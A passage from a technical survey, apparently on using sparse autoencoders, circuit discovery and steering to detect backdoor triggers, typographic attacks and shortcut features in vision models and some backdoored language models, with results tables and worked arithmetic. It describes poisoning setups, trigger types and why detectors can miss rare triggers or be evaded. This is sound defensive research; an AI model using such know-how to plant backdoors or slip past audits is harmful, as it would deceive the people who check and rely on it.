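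They also examined adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes computed by an optimiser, here PGD, to make the model fail. PGD used no information about the trigger. On the CIFAR-100 models with 10 percent poisoning, it moved 1,327 of 3,200 clean images to the target class for BPP, 128 for WaNet and only 7 for the blended trigger. In layer 7, the changes that led to the target class had an average cosine similarity with r of 0.84 for BPP and 0.72 for WaNet, but 0.08 for BadNet. An auditor might therefore be able to estimate the direction of some subtle triggers from clean images alone. This approach would not find a visible patch, because PGD can change each pixel only slightly. It also doesn't reliably identify the target class, since for some models other classes received as many of the altered images.

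### One direction or several

Related work supports the idea that a backdoor occupies a small part of a network's activation space, but not always a single separate direction. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch et al., 2026) computed the same averaged difference in convolutional networks. It found that even after defences had neutralised the known trigger, other input patterns could still activate the backdoor more than 90 percent of the time.

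*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) looks at weights instead of activations, comparing how backdoored and ordinary fine-tuning change vision-language models. Most of the main directions of change line up to within 30 degrees, but a few are nearly at right angles to anything in the ordinary update, and these encode the backdoor. In language models, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests, so removing it also weakens refusal.

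A trigger can also change many of a network's downstream features. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) fine-tuned two CLIP classifiers on CIFAR-10, one with a BadNet backdoor, and used text descriptions to label the concepts each attention head responded to. Adding the trigger changed these concepts substantially in the backdoored model and hardly at all in the clean one. So an auditor who compared a dictionary's latents on triggered and clean images might find many differences, most of them in latents that reflect the trigger's effects rather than detect the trigger itself.

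All of the experiments above that searched for a direction in backdoored image classifiers started with a known trigger, and Karayalçin and colleagues leave finding r without the trigger to future work. The results show that a compact feature often exists, but not that a dictionary trained on clean images would contain it.

### A test that needs neither images nor trigger

The same researchers also tried to detect backdoors directly from the weights, by looking for unusually strong links between a transformer's early layers and one class. Let cᵢ be the row of the final classification matrix for class i, and W an output matrix in an early layer. The entries of |cᵢᵀW| measure how strongly each input to W pushes the model's output directly towards or away from class i. The class's score sᵢ is the total number of these entries above a threshold t across the first few layers.

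The test then compares the highest score with the second highest:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t),

where σ is the standard deviation of all the scores except the highest. A Z above 3 counts as a sign of a backdoor. If the top two scores were 50 and 5 and σ were 3, Z would be 15, and the top class would be the suspected target.

The test detected WaNet and BPP easily, was often borderline on SSBA, and failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. This fits the steering results, in which the subtle triggers reached the CLS token earlier. The test therefore complements defences that look for unusual attention patterns, which work best on patch triggers.

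The test takes about a minute per model, but an auditor would have to choose t and the number of layers in advance. Karayalçin and colleagues tried a grid of settings for each model. WaNet's target class stood out under many settings, and SSBA's stood out under fewer. They don't report a false-alarm rate for clean models, and they expect that an attacker who controls training could evade the test fairly easily.

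### Tracing the connections

A direction shows what a network represents at one point, but not how the information got there or where it goes next. Circuit discovery is the search for the connections that produce a particular behaviour. A connection is the contribution that one component, such as an attention head or an MLP, makes to another's input through the residual stream.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, adapted a method from language models to vision transformers and called it Vi-CD. To find the circuit for a class such as "zebra", it works as follows:

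1. Take 128 pictures of zebras that the model classifies correctly. Make a copy of each in which an image-editing model has replaced the zebra with plausible background.
2. Run both versions and record what every component adds to the residual stream.
3. Take one connection at a time and replace its contribution with the value from the zebra-free copy. If the score for "zebra" hardly falls, remove the connection from the circuit for good.
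4. Test the remaining circuit by giving its connections their values from the zebra pictures and all others their values from the copies. If the model still answers "zebra" about as often as before, the circuit is called faithful.

Suppose an MLP receives 3.0 from head A and 1.0 from head B on a zebra picture, and 0.5 from A and 0.9 from B on the copy. Replacing B's contribution with its value on the copy changes the total from 4.0 to 3.9, so B's connection can probably be removed. Doing the same for A changes the total to 1.5, so A's connection probably has to be kept.

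Testing every connection separately is slow. Vi-CD reduces the number of connections by treating all the heads in a block as sharing one input, but it still has to test each remaining connection at least once. An older method, EAP-IG, estimates all the effects from gradients, which is much faster, but its circuits were about ten times larger than Vi-CD's for the same accuracy. On a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD kept almost perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10 percent of the connections.

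Circuits for similar classes overlapped. The Pembroke corgi circuit, for example, shared more connections with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver circuit. But repeated searches for the same class, using different pictures, returned different circuits. Żukowska and colleagues measured the overlap between these circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, and it was about 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections that had 80 in common would score 0.67. About a third of connections appeared in at least 90 percent of searches for the same class, and those starting from attention heads were the least stable. They think the network has several partly redundant ways to recognise a class. If so, a single circuit doesn't show every route that a backdoor might use.

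For shortcuts, the choice of copies matters even more. The edited pictures keep their backgrounds, so a connection that carries only background information has nearly the same value in both versions, and Vi-CD removes it. Żukowska and colleagues intended this, because they wanted circuits for objects. But a classifier that identified waterbirds by the water behind them would have its shortcut removed from the circuit before anyone could see it. Finding that shortcut requires copies that change the background instead, which means suspecting the background first. (Researchers have also traced circuits for individual concepts on Waterbirds.)

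### Steering against written words

Żukowska and colleagues did not test Vi-CD on planted backdoors. They tested it on typographic attacks, like the "iPod" note on the apple. The model was a version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They tried 29 words and kept 13 that worked well as attacks. ("Orange" in large letters changed the label 56.5 percent of the time, and "projectile" never did.)

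For each word they made pairs of pictures with and without the text, and used Vi-CD to find the connections responsible for the wrong label. They then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did, but separately for each component and patch. While the model processes a new picture, steering removes some of this difference from the circuit's components. If h is a component's output and v the averaged difference, the new output is

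h − α · max(0, h · v / ‖v‖²) · v.

The maximum ensures that nothing changes when h points away from v, and α sets the strength. The table gives average percentages before and after steering.

| Text | ASR | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 57.0 → 55.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 57.1 → 55.7 | 34.7 → 49.1 |
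| Words around the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 57.1 → 49.9 | 34.4 → 45.0 |

The reported results use the value of α that reduced ASR by 90 percent, so the loss of accuracy is a better measure of success than the fall in ASR. Accuracy fell by 1.2 and 1.4 points for text on the picture, but by 7.2 points for text around the border. Steering the same number of connections outside the circuit did not reduce ASR until accuracy had fallen badly, so the choice of connections mattered.

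This defence needed examples of the attack that matched the particular word and style of lettering. A second test, on the RoCOCO benchmark, did not need such specific examples. RoCOCO inserts words such as weapon names into captions, and a model that matches images to captions may then choose an altered caption for a harmless picture. Żukowska and colleagues call this a label-corruption attack, although it changes captions rather than class labels. They built circuits from ordinary pictures of rifles, assault rifles and revolvers, then used those circuits to suppress weapon-related information in the image encoder.

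Steering the circuits cut the share of harmless pictures matched to an altered caption from 11.68 percent to between 4.86 and 5.69 percent, while ordinary retrieval stayed about the same or improved slightly. Steering random connections also cut the share, to about 9 percent, so roughly 40 percent of the improvement came from disturbing the encoder in almost any way. Finding the circuits required no examples of altered captions, but the experimenters knew that the attack involved weapons.

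### Finding the heads that read

Can an auditor find the part of CLIP that reads without first collecting attacks? Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, did this with a feature dictionary. (SAE latents can suppress typographic attacks too, but the aim here was to identify whole attention heads.)

A transcoder was trained on the attention step in each of the last 20 percent of CLIP's blocks, using ImageNet images without their labels. Each attention head has its own encoder, so every latent belongs to exactly one head. A shared decoder predicts the output of the whole attention step.

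The first method for finding reading heads is the Clarity Score, which averages the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the pictures that most activate a latent. A latent for Siamese cats scores high because its pictures look alike. A latent for text scores low because its pictures may show a camera lens, a book and a street sign, which share only lettering. A head counts as a reading head if its latents' average score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for its layer.

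This is nearly the same calculation as Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score, but Liu and colleagues were looking for the low scorers.

The second measure, called nTAS, uses synthetic text. The experimenters shrink each picture slightly and print a word in the strip this leaves along one edge, so they know which tokens contain text. They then calculate how much extra attention to each token would strengthen a latent. If aₜ is the attention paid to token t and gₜ is how well that token's content matches the latent, the effect is

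aₜ(gₜ − Σ aₛgₛ),

which is positive when token t supports the latent more than the average token does. Let T be the average of the positive effects over text tokens and O the average over other patches. The score is T / (T + O), so a latent with T = 0.03 and O = 0.01 scores 0.75.

To suppress a reading head, Liu and colleagues redirect all of the CLS token's attention in that head to the CLS token itself, so the head can no longer pass it information from the image patches. They compared this with two earlier defences: Defense-Prefix, which learns an addition to the text prompt, and Dyslexify, which searches for reading heads by testing them one by one. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five sizes of CLIP. The last three columns give accuracy on sets of attacked pictures.

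| Defence | Data needed | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | labelled images | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | labelled images | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Clarity Score | unlabelled images | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| nTAS | unlabelled images, synthetic text | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

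Accuracy improved most on the Disentangling set, which has 171 pictures of objects with sticky notes. On one model, it rose from 39.4 to 86.2 percent. Clean accuracy fell most on the biggest model, where the Clarity Score version lowered it by 3.3 points. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large reduced this loss to 0.4 points, but the experimenters needed attacked pictures to set the threshold.

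Randomly chosen heads did worse on average than those chosen by Clarity Score. Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads for each model and tested them on a further benchmark of synthetic attacks. The average change ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model, while the Clarity Score heads gained 12.8 to 23.3. But on the biggest model, the best random set did almost as well as the Clarity Score heads, with a gain of 12.6.

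The dictionary helped mainly when no synthetic text was available. The head rankings were checked by suppressing heads one at a time and measuring how much accuracy recovered. On the smallest model, the rank correlation with this measured effect was 0.71 for the Clarity Score, 0.57 for nTAS, and 0.65 for a simple gradient method that used synthetic text and no dictionary. On a larger model, the correlations were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.40, respectively. Someone who can already produce examples of the fault may therefore not need a dictionary to locate it. The Clarity Score does need one, and it worked much worse with a dictionary that mixed the heads together, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.12 on the two models.

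The Clarity Score can also fail when the text in the scoring images varies too little. When the experimenters printed only five different words on the images, the correlation on the smallest model fell from 0.61 to 0.17. Pictures with the same word have similar CLIP embeddings, so the text latents no longer looked unfocused. Comparing the pictures with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, brought the correlation back to 0.59.

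These results come from a favourable case for an auditor. Ordinary photographs are full of labels, signs and watermarks, so the dictionary had plenty of text to learn from, but it would not have many examples of a planted patch. Liu and colleagues also knew they were looking for text. A low Clarity Score means only that a latent's pictures look unrelated, and someone still has to work out what they share.

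The heads respond to the shapes of letters rather than to meaning. On the smallest model, scrambled letters produced almost the same nTAS ranking as real words. Suppressing these heads presumably makes CLIP worse at reading text that matters, such as a street sign, but Liu and colleagues did not measure this.

The method was much less effective on the image encoders of larger vision-language models. On questions about attacked pictures, it slightly improved the accuracy of Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL but not that of InternVL3.5. On one of these models, suppressing random heads worked about as well as suppressing the selected ones for easy and medium questions, and the choice of heads mattered mainly for the hardest questions.

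## Searching a dictionary for an unknown trigger

The search for CLIP's reading heads began with a fault already known to involve text. Someone checking a downloaded classifier for a planted trigger usually has no such lead and must look for a suspicious latent among tens of thousands. The search method depends on whether the auditor also has pictures containing the trigger, a clean version of the model, or neither.

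### With triggered pictures

An auditor may have triggered pictures because a run-time detector stopped them, or because someone looked into a series of odd errors. If the auditor can remove the trigger from these pictures, or copy it onto clean ones, the result is a set of pairs that differ only in the trigger. The auditor runs both pictures of each pair through the model and the SAE, and gives latent j the score

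Δⱼ = (1/n) Σ (zⱼ(x′ᵢ) − zⱼ(xᵢ)),

where zⱼ is the latent's strength, xᵢ is a clean picture and x′ᵢ is the same picture with the trigger. This is the averaged difference that Karayalçin and colleagues used to find a backdoor direction, calculated for one latent at a time. If a latent has strengths of 0.1, 0 and 0.2 on three clean pictures and 2.1, 1.9 and 2.3 on the triggered copies, it scores 2.0. A latent for dogs responds about equally to both copies of a dog picture, so it scores near zero.

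In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) ran a search of this kind on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They used an adversarial patch to attack ordinary models, which had no backdoor. While a simulated robot worked on a task, they switched the patch on and off and measured how closely each latent's strength followed it. Several latents tracked the patch across multiple episodes.

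A latent that tracks the trigger does not necessarily cause the misbehaviour. It may respond to the patch's colour or edges, which the model would detect even without a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined latents in a language model whose trigger makes it switch to French. It rated each latent by its F1 score, which combines the share of triggered inputs the latent catches with the share of its detections that are correct. Individual latents often had nearly perfect F1 scores, but these were a poor guide to which latents controlled the switch to French. An auditor should therefore turn off the top-ranked latents on triggered pictures to see whether the correct labels return, then turn them on in clean pictures to see whether the target label appears.

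Detection may not require a dictionary if enough triggered examples are available. Reese and colleagues describe a simpler method for backdoored language models. They average the activations for inputs that set off the backdoor, average those for other inputs, and use the difference as a detector. On backdoors from 40 models, the best layer's detector had a median AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935, though picking the best layer after seeing the results makes these figures somewhat optimistic. The detector can show that an input has set off the backdoor, but not which part of the input did it. A dictionary latent comes with reference images that might help explain what it responds to.

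### With a clean reference model

An auditor who also has the clean model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from can run the same pictures through both and compare the latents. Each latent's score is its average strength in the suspect model minus its average strength in the clean one. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies this approach to language models. It encodes the activations of a clean model and its backdoored counterpart with a public SAE made for that model family, and selects the latents that shift most.

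However, that comparison used prompts containing the trigger. A backdoored classifier behaves normally on images without the trigger, so comparing it with its clean counterpart on those images mainly reveals side effects of the fine-tuning. These may include a trace of the backdoor, but the latent that detects the trigger should be inactive.

Having both triggered pictures and a reference model allows a better test. Suppose a latent's average strength is as follows:

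| | Clean pictures | Triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Suspect model | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The trigger raises the latent by 0.7 in the suspect model and by 0.2 in the clean model, which has no backdoor. The difference, 0.5, is the part of the increase that appears only when the suspect model is given the trigger. Comparing the two models on triggered pictures alone would give 0.6, because it would include the 0.1 by which fine-tuning raised the latent on all pictures.

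Any comparison between models also has to use latents that mean the same thing in both. Encoding both models with one dictionary ensures this, but a dictionary trained only on the clean model's activations may have no latent for the backdoor. Training a separate dictionary on each model may produce such a latent, but latent 512 in one dictionary would not correspond to latent 512 in the other. Researchers have tried training one dictionary on both models together, or on the difference between their activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares these two approaches on language models.

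### With neither

Without triggered pictures or a clean model, the auditor can ask which latents would push the classifier towards each class if they were active. For class c, let g_c be the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activation, averaged over clean pictures. It gives the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the score fastest. If dⱼ is the latent's direction, its score for that class is

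eⱼ,c = dⱼ · g_c.

Suppose dⱼ = (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient is (2, 1) for "frog" and (−1, 0.5) for "truck". The latent scores 2.0 for "frog" and −0.2 for "truck", so strengthening it slightly makes "frog" more likely. The auditor looks at the top latents for "frog". Most should have reference images of frogs, or of ponds and leaves. A latent that scores high for "frog" but has hardly any reference images, or has images of unrelated things, is worth investigating.

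The gradient score can detect a trigger latent that is inactive on clean pictures. Switching each latent off and measuring how much the class score falls would miss it, since switching off a latent already at zero changes nothing. However, the gradient score is reliable only for small changes, so the auditor should confirm the best candidates by adding them at realistic strengths.

Latents that strongly affect the output are common. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* reports that 10 to 15 percent of latents in deeper layers can steer the model. At that rate, a dictionary of 49,152 latents would have about 5,000 to 7,000 steerable latents, nearly all presumably harmless. A steerable latent is suspicious if its reference images don't explain its effect, but many rare latents have unclear reference images even in models with no backdoor.

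A trigger latent could also be mistaken for an ordinary frog feature if its direction mixes the trigger with the target class, as some backdoor directions in vision transformers seem to do.

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried a related search on language models. They assumed that the auditor knows the bad behaviour but has no prompts that cause it, which is like knowing the target class but not the trigger. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt was about a certain subject, such as fruit. One method used SAE latents to trace what contributed to the reply. Others learned a steering vector that produced the reply, then looked for latents with similar directions. These methods recovered the triggers in the toy models but failed in more realistic settings, such as a model that had learned a false fact from synthetic documents.

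They also restricted the search to triggers with a meaning, such as fruit or a particular year, and left out arbitrary strings. A small coloured square is more like an arbitrary string, so a search that compares candidates with understandable latents would probably work better when the trigger is a pair of sunglasses than when it is a coloured square.

### Why a dictionary may lack the trigger

All of these searches can succeed only if something in the dictionary represents the trigger. There is little reason to expect SAE training to produce such a representation when the trigger is rare.

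Suppose a feature appears in a share p of the training activations and adds a vector of length s each time. If no latent represents it, and no other latents can make up for it, the squared reconstruction error on those activations is higher by s². Adding a latent for the feature removes this error, so the average error falls by about

p × s².

Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a latent for a feature reduces the SAE's average squared reconstruction error by roughly the feature's frequency times its squared length. For a trigger with a squared length of 9 that appears in 1 of 3,000 pictures, the rate that Casper and colleagues used for their patches, the reduction is 9/3,000 = 0.003. For an ordinary feature with a squared length of only 1 that appears in 2 percent of pictures, it is 0.02, nearly seven times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one more latent, training favours the ordinary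 feature. The trigger would need a squared length of 60 to match it.

Heavier poisoning makes the dictionary more likely to learn a latent for the trigger. In the frog example, the attacker patches 1 percent of the training images, so the same trigger would be worth 0.09, which could easily be enough. But this helps only an auditor who has the poisoned training set and trains the dictionary on it.

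A small trigger is even rarer for an SAE trained on separate image patches. If it fills one of a picture's 196 patches and appears in 1 of 3,000 pictures, it is in 1 of 588,000 patches, and its latent is worth about 0.000015. An ordinary feature that fills a quarter of the patches in 2 percent of pictures is worth 0.005, more than 300 times as much. Sampling strong activations more often, as Gorton did for InceptionV1, would narrow the gap if the trigger produces a strong activation.

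Dictionaries shared by two models may have the same difficulty. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a conference talk, describes Kumar's hypothesis that a shared dictionary can miss a change caused by a backdoor because it has so much else to represent.

If the auditor trains the dictionary only on clean pictures, p is zero and a latent for the trigger would not reduce the training loss. Latents that the SAE learned for something else can still respond to the trigger, because the encoder turns any activation into a list of strengths. Horiba and colleagues trained their SAE only on undisturbed robot runs, yet several of its latents tracked the adversarial patch.

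Their attempt to use one of these latents as a defence suggests that this is what happened. They suppressed the latent that followed the patch most consistently and measured how often the robot completed its task. In runs without a patch, suppressing it throughout lowered the success rate from 54.4 to 35.2 percent on one model and from 41.4 to 19.0 percent on another. The latent apparently carried information the robots needed for ordinary work, so an auditor looking at its reference images would see that information rather than the patch.

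It worked better to suppress the latent only when a separate detector flagged the patch. In runs where the patch appeared ten times, the first model's success rate rose from 26.0 to 32.4 percent. The detector was a linear probe on the model's activations, so the dictionary provided the latent to suppress but was not used to detect the patch.

*LLM Forensics* found that latents separated triggered from control inputs especially well when the SAE's training data included triggered examples. An auditor can add such examples only after finding the trigger, or at least a collection of inputs that contain it.

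### Innocent latents that look suspicious

The size of a dictionary also leads to false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 0.1 percent of latents unrelated to the trigger, it will wrongly flag about 49 of PatchSAE's 49,152 latents. Even if one latent represents the trigger and the test always catches it, only about one in 50 flagged latents will be the right one.

A person could look through 50 latents in an afternoon, but a clean model would also produce about 49 flags, so a list of suspicious latents is no evidence of a backdoor. Searching all 12 layers of a transformer raises the number of false flags to about 590. Ranking latents by their effect on each class produces even more, because each latent is tested once per class. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, one layer requires 49 million tests and produces about 49,000 false flags.

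The auditor would have to lower the error rate to about 0.002 percent to expect no more than one false flag in a single layer. Repeating the test on new pictures is easier. If the errors were due to chance, a second test with a 0.1 percent error rate would leave an average of 0.05 false flags out of the original 49. But some latents unrelated to a backdoor respond consistently. A latent for small bright squares will respond to a patch trigger every time, even in a clean model, so repeating the test won't remove it. The auditor also needs a control, such as a harmless patch of similar size and brightness, to check whether the latent responds specifically to the trigger.

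### TrojAI's test on language models

The TrojAI programme ran a text experiment with such a control. Reese and colleagues describe two versions of RoBERTa, a language model used here to answer questions about a passage. One version was clean, and the other had a backdoor that made it give "playfully" as its answer whenever that word appeared in the passage. The experimenters trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the MLP outputs of all 12 layers. Many latents looked meaningful. Some responded to words about quantity and others to words about music.

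The experimenters then collected three sets of Wikipedia passages: passages containing "playfully", passages containing "talkative", and a random sample. "Talkative" was the control, a non-trigger word that occurs about as often as the trigger.

Passages with "playfully" may differ from others in subject and style, which would change the active latents even in a clean model. To limit this effect, the experimenters recorded latents only at neutral words of the same type, using seven topics such as years and names of US cities. In a sentence about information collected in 2024, for example, they recorded only the latents active on "2024".

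Next, they measured the overlap between the latents active in two sets of passages, dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. If the SAE had learned a backdoor latent, "playfully" should activate it in the backdoored model but not in the clean one, so the overlap between triggered and random passages should be lower in the backdoored model.

The overlap was lower in several layers, but it was also lower between passages without the trigger, so the trigger could not be the reason. Without the control word, the experimenters might have mistaken a general difference between the two models, or between their dictionaries, for a backdoor latent. They found no evidence in this experiment that the SAEs had learned one.

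The test could easily have missed such a latent, because a single latent barely changes the overlap. Suppose each set of passages activates 50 latents and 40 are active in both. The overlap is 40/60, or 0.667. If the trigger activates one more latent, the overlap falls to 40/61, or 0.656. Ordinary variation between passages could easily hide this difference of about 0.01. A more sensitive test would have been to list the latents that respond to "playfully" but not to "talkative", and only in the backdoored model.

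The experimenters recorded activity only on neutral words, which may also have hidden the latent. If it was active only on the trigger word "playfully", they would have missed it unless the network had copied information about the trigger to the neutral words.

The trigger was also very rare. The random set contained 0.01 percent of all passages and was about as large as the set with "playfully", so roughly 1 passage in 10,000 contained the word. With up to 512 tokens per passage, that is about one token in five million. If the SAEs were trained on similar text, a latent for the trigger would barely have reduced their training loss.

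The experiment used only one backdoored model and one trigger, so it can't show how often dictionaries miss backdoors, even in language models, and Reese and colleagues don't claim that it does. They point out that SAEs are hard to train without supervision and suggest using knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour during training.

### Detecting attacked pictures

Dictionaries have had more success at detecting adversarial examples, which need no backdoor. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents a detector called SAEgis for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The experimenters trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 500,000 samples of ordinary data. The detector works as follows:

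1. Run 800 clean and 100 attacked pictures through the model. For each picture, score every latent by its highest strength on any image token, multiplied by log(1 + the number of tokens where it is active).
2. Subtract each latent's average score on clean pictures from its average on attacked ones, and keep the 256 latents with the largest differences.
3. For a new picture, count how many of these latents are active on an average image token.
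4. Flag the picture if the count is higher than for 98 percent of a separate set of clean pictures.

The logarithm keeps widespread latents from dominating. A latent with a highest strength of 4 scores 5.5 if it is active on three tokens and 18.5 if it is active on 100. The score slightly more than triples, although the number of tokens grows 33-fold.

The table compares SAEgis with its two main competitors, using average results in percent. The dense baseline skips the dictionary and checks whether a picture's raw activation is closer to the average for clean pictures or for attacked ones. PIP trains a classifier on the model's attention patterns when the model is given an irrelevant question. SAEgis and the dense baseline both combine three layers. The last three columns are for detectors built on one kind of picture and tested on another, such as everyday photographs and medical images.

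| Detector | F1, same kind | Precision, new kind | Recall, new kind | F1, new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense baseline | 98.0 | 71.4 | 99.9 | 82.2 |
| PIP | 95.0 | 96.8 | 70.4 | 79.4 |
| SAEgis | 97.3 | 93.1 | 96.2 | 94.4 |

The dictionary helped only on new kinds of pictures, where its advantage was clear. The dense baseline still caught nearly every attack on these pictures, and its errors were false alarms. Resetting its threshold with clean pictures of the new kind might therefore remove much of SAEgis's lead.

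SAEgis's own threshold could also fail. A version using a single layer was set up on everyday photographs and then applied to medical images. It was meant to flag about 2 in 100 clean pictures, but its reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 41. Combining three layers reduced this to about 13. The single layer also transferred badly between attacks. On one set of photographs, it caught 95 percent of attacks when the experimenters had chosen the latents using the same attack method, but only 35 percent when they had used an older one. With latents chosen using the older method, an early layer caught 91 percent, perhaps because different attacks leave similar fine textures, and the three layers together caught 99 percent.

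Finding a backdoor differs from the task in SAEgis, which uses examples of an attack to detect attacked pictures sent to a model that nobody has tampered with. Even 10 attacked pictures gave an F1 of about 80 percent. An auditor looking for a backdoor has to judge the model itself, often with no examples. The signals may also differ. SAEgis needed at least 128 latents for stable recall, which suggests that adversarial changes affect many features a little, whereas Karayalçin and colleagues could disable most backdoors by removing one direction. SAEgis used a dictionary trained on ordinary data, but it didn't test whether anyone could use such a dictionary to find a planted rule without examples of the attack.

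### A sparse dictionary on backdoored classifiers

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used an SAE to find an unknown trigger in a backdoored image classifier. The closest direct test, *CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020), used an older kind of sparse dictionary. Its defence stops triggered pictures at run time and relies on the dictionary's inability to represent the trigger.

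CLEANN cuts each picture into squares 4 or 8 pixels wide and converts each square into frequencies, which measure how quickly its colours change from pixel to pixel. It builds the dictionary from squares of clean pictures, starting with a few random ones and then adding others, favouring those that the existing entries rebuild worst. CLEANN then rebuilds each square of a new picture from five entries. The error is small for ordinary squares but large for a trigger with unusual patterns. CLEANN blanks out the suspicious squares before the picture reaches the classifier.

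A second dictionary does the same for activations near the end of the network. CLEANN passes the rebuilt activation to the last layers. The rebuilding is meant to remove the trigger's effect and restore the correct label.

False alarms are also a problem here, because each picture contains many squares. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 64 squares of 4 by 4 pixels. If CLEANN wrongly flagged each square 0.1 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6 percent, of clean pictures. CLEANN therefore discards small isolated flags and keeps larger connected areas.

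Javaheripi and colleagues tested CLEANN on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (VGGFace). The table gives percentages and includes published results for Neural Cleanse, the original trigger-inversion method, where Javaheripi and colleagues list them.

| Data and trigger | ASR with CLEANN | Accuracy lost | Correct label restored | ASR after Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
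| Digits, white square | 100.0 → 0.0 | 0.1 | 98.7 | 0.6 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 99.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.7 | 0.1 |
| Traffic signs, Firefox logo | 99.8 → 1.7 | 0.4 | 83.5 | not listed |
| Faces, square | 93.5 → 0.0 | 0.8 | 70.1 | 3.7 |
| Faces, watermark | 58.6 → 0.0 | 2.0 | 41.4 | 0.0 |

CLEANN stopped nearly all of the attacks. The comparison with Neural Cleanse is loose, because the two defences protected different copies of the models and Neural Cleanse also retrained them. All the triggers were visible patterns that worked on every class, and the attacker had poisoned 10 percent of the training data for the digits and traffic signs. For faces, the input-checking settings differ between the square trigger and the watermark trigger, although both use ordinary pictures from the same dataset. This suggests that the settings were partly tuned to the trigger, which a real defender couldn't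 do.

The results are also weak evidence on whether sparse features inside a network reveal backdoors. The part of CLEANN that examines pixels doesn't use the classifier. The dictionary for activations was hardly sparse in the test with a white square on traffic signs, where it could use 80 entries to rebuild a vector of 85 numbers. Javaheripi and colleagues don't report separate results for the two parts in their main comparison, so the pixel check may account for most of CLEANN's performance. That check would probably be less useful against a natural object such as a pair of sunglasses, whose frequencies resemble those of other objects, and they acknowledge that physical triggers might evade it.

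SAEgis also tested reconstruction error as a warning sign and found almost no difference between clean and attacked pictures. This may be because its tests include attacks that make a picture's internal activations resemble those of another picture, whereas CLEANN looks for strange pixels. An SAE can reconstruct such activations well because they look normal, even though they belong to the wrong picture. A successful backdoor may have the same effect in late layers, where the activations for a patched truck may resemble those for a frog.

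### Cost and access compared with trigger inversion

CLEANN takes little data or computation to set up. It needed 500 clean, unlabeled pictures for the digits, 430 for the traffic signs and 2,622 for the faces. Preparation took 11 seconds for the traffic signs and 51 seconds for the faces on one graphics card. Trigger inversion runs a separate search for each class, so checking all 2,622 people in the face model at 300 steps per class would take nearly 800,000 steps. But inversion can identify a target class and a possible trigger before anyone uses the backdoor. CLEANN doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor, and it has to process every picture for as long as the model is in use. In software, it processed 11 to 28 pictures per second, depending on the hardware.

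An SAE needs far more data than either. SAEgis used 500,000 samples for each layer it examined, and Gorton used five billion activations for InceptionV1. An auditor with only a few hundred clean images would have to find more elsewhere or use a public dictionary trained on a clean model. Once the dictionary exists, ranking its latents by their effect on each class is quick because it requires no search for a trigger, but people then have to examine the candidates, which takes longer. Like the usual form of inversion, this method requires access to the model's weights.

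*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) uses inversion to reconstruct triggers for CLIP, the kind of model for which most vision SAEs exist. In one test, the experimenters planted backdoors in the image encoder, using noise, a triangle pattern or written text blended into images as the trigger. The method separated the backdoored models from clean ones and identified the target class each time. Its reconstructed triggers had success rates of 98.8 percent for noise, 96.9 percent for the triangle pattern and 62.4 percent for text, compared with 99.7, 86.1 and 94.7 percent for the real triggers.

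In a separate repair test, fine-tuning with the reconstructed triggers cut the average ASR from 84.4 to 6.1 percent, while fine-tuning on clean pictures alone left it at 64.6 percent. Three blended patterns are a small sample, and the written text was clearly harder to reconstruct. Still, these results are evidence that inversion can work for an auditor who has a suspect CLIP model and no triggered pictures. No comparable test of an SAE search exists.

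## Finding and removing shortcut features

Dictionaries are better suited to finding shortcut features than triggers, because shortcut features are common in ordinary pictures. An SAE trained on Waterbirds should learn a latent for water, and the reference images for that latent should show lakes and rivers. Unlike a trigger latent, the water latent is active on pictures the auditor already has, so the auditor can test it by switching it off.

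Someone who already suspects that the background matters can sort the images by land or water background, find the latents that differ between the two sets, and switch them off. Without that suspicion, they would first have to notice that the background matters, which is much more like searching for an unknown trigger. Nearly all the accuracy figures for Waterbirds and CelebA come from experimenters who knew the shortcut in advance, so these figures measure how well a dictionary can remove a shortcut and are little evidence that it could have revealed one.

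### A search through all of ImageNet

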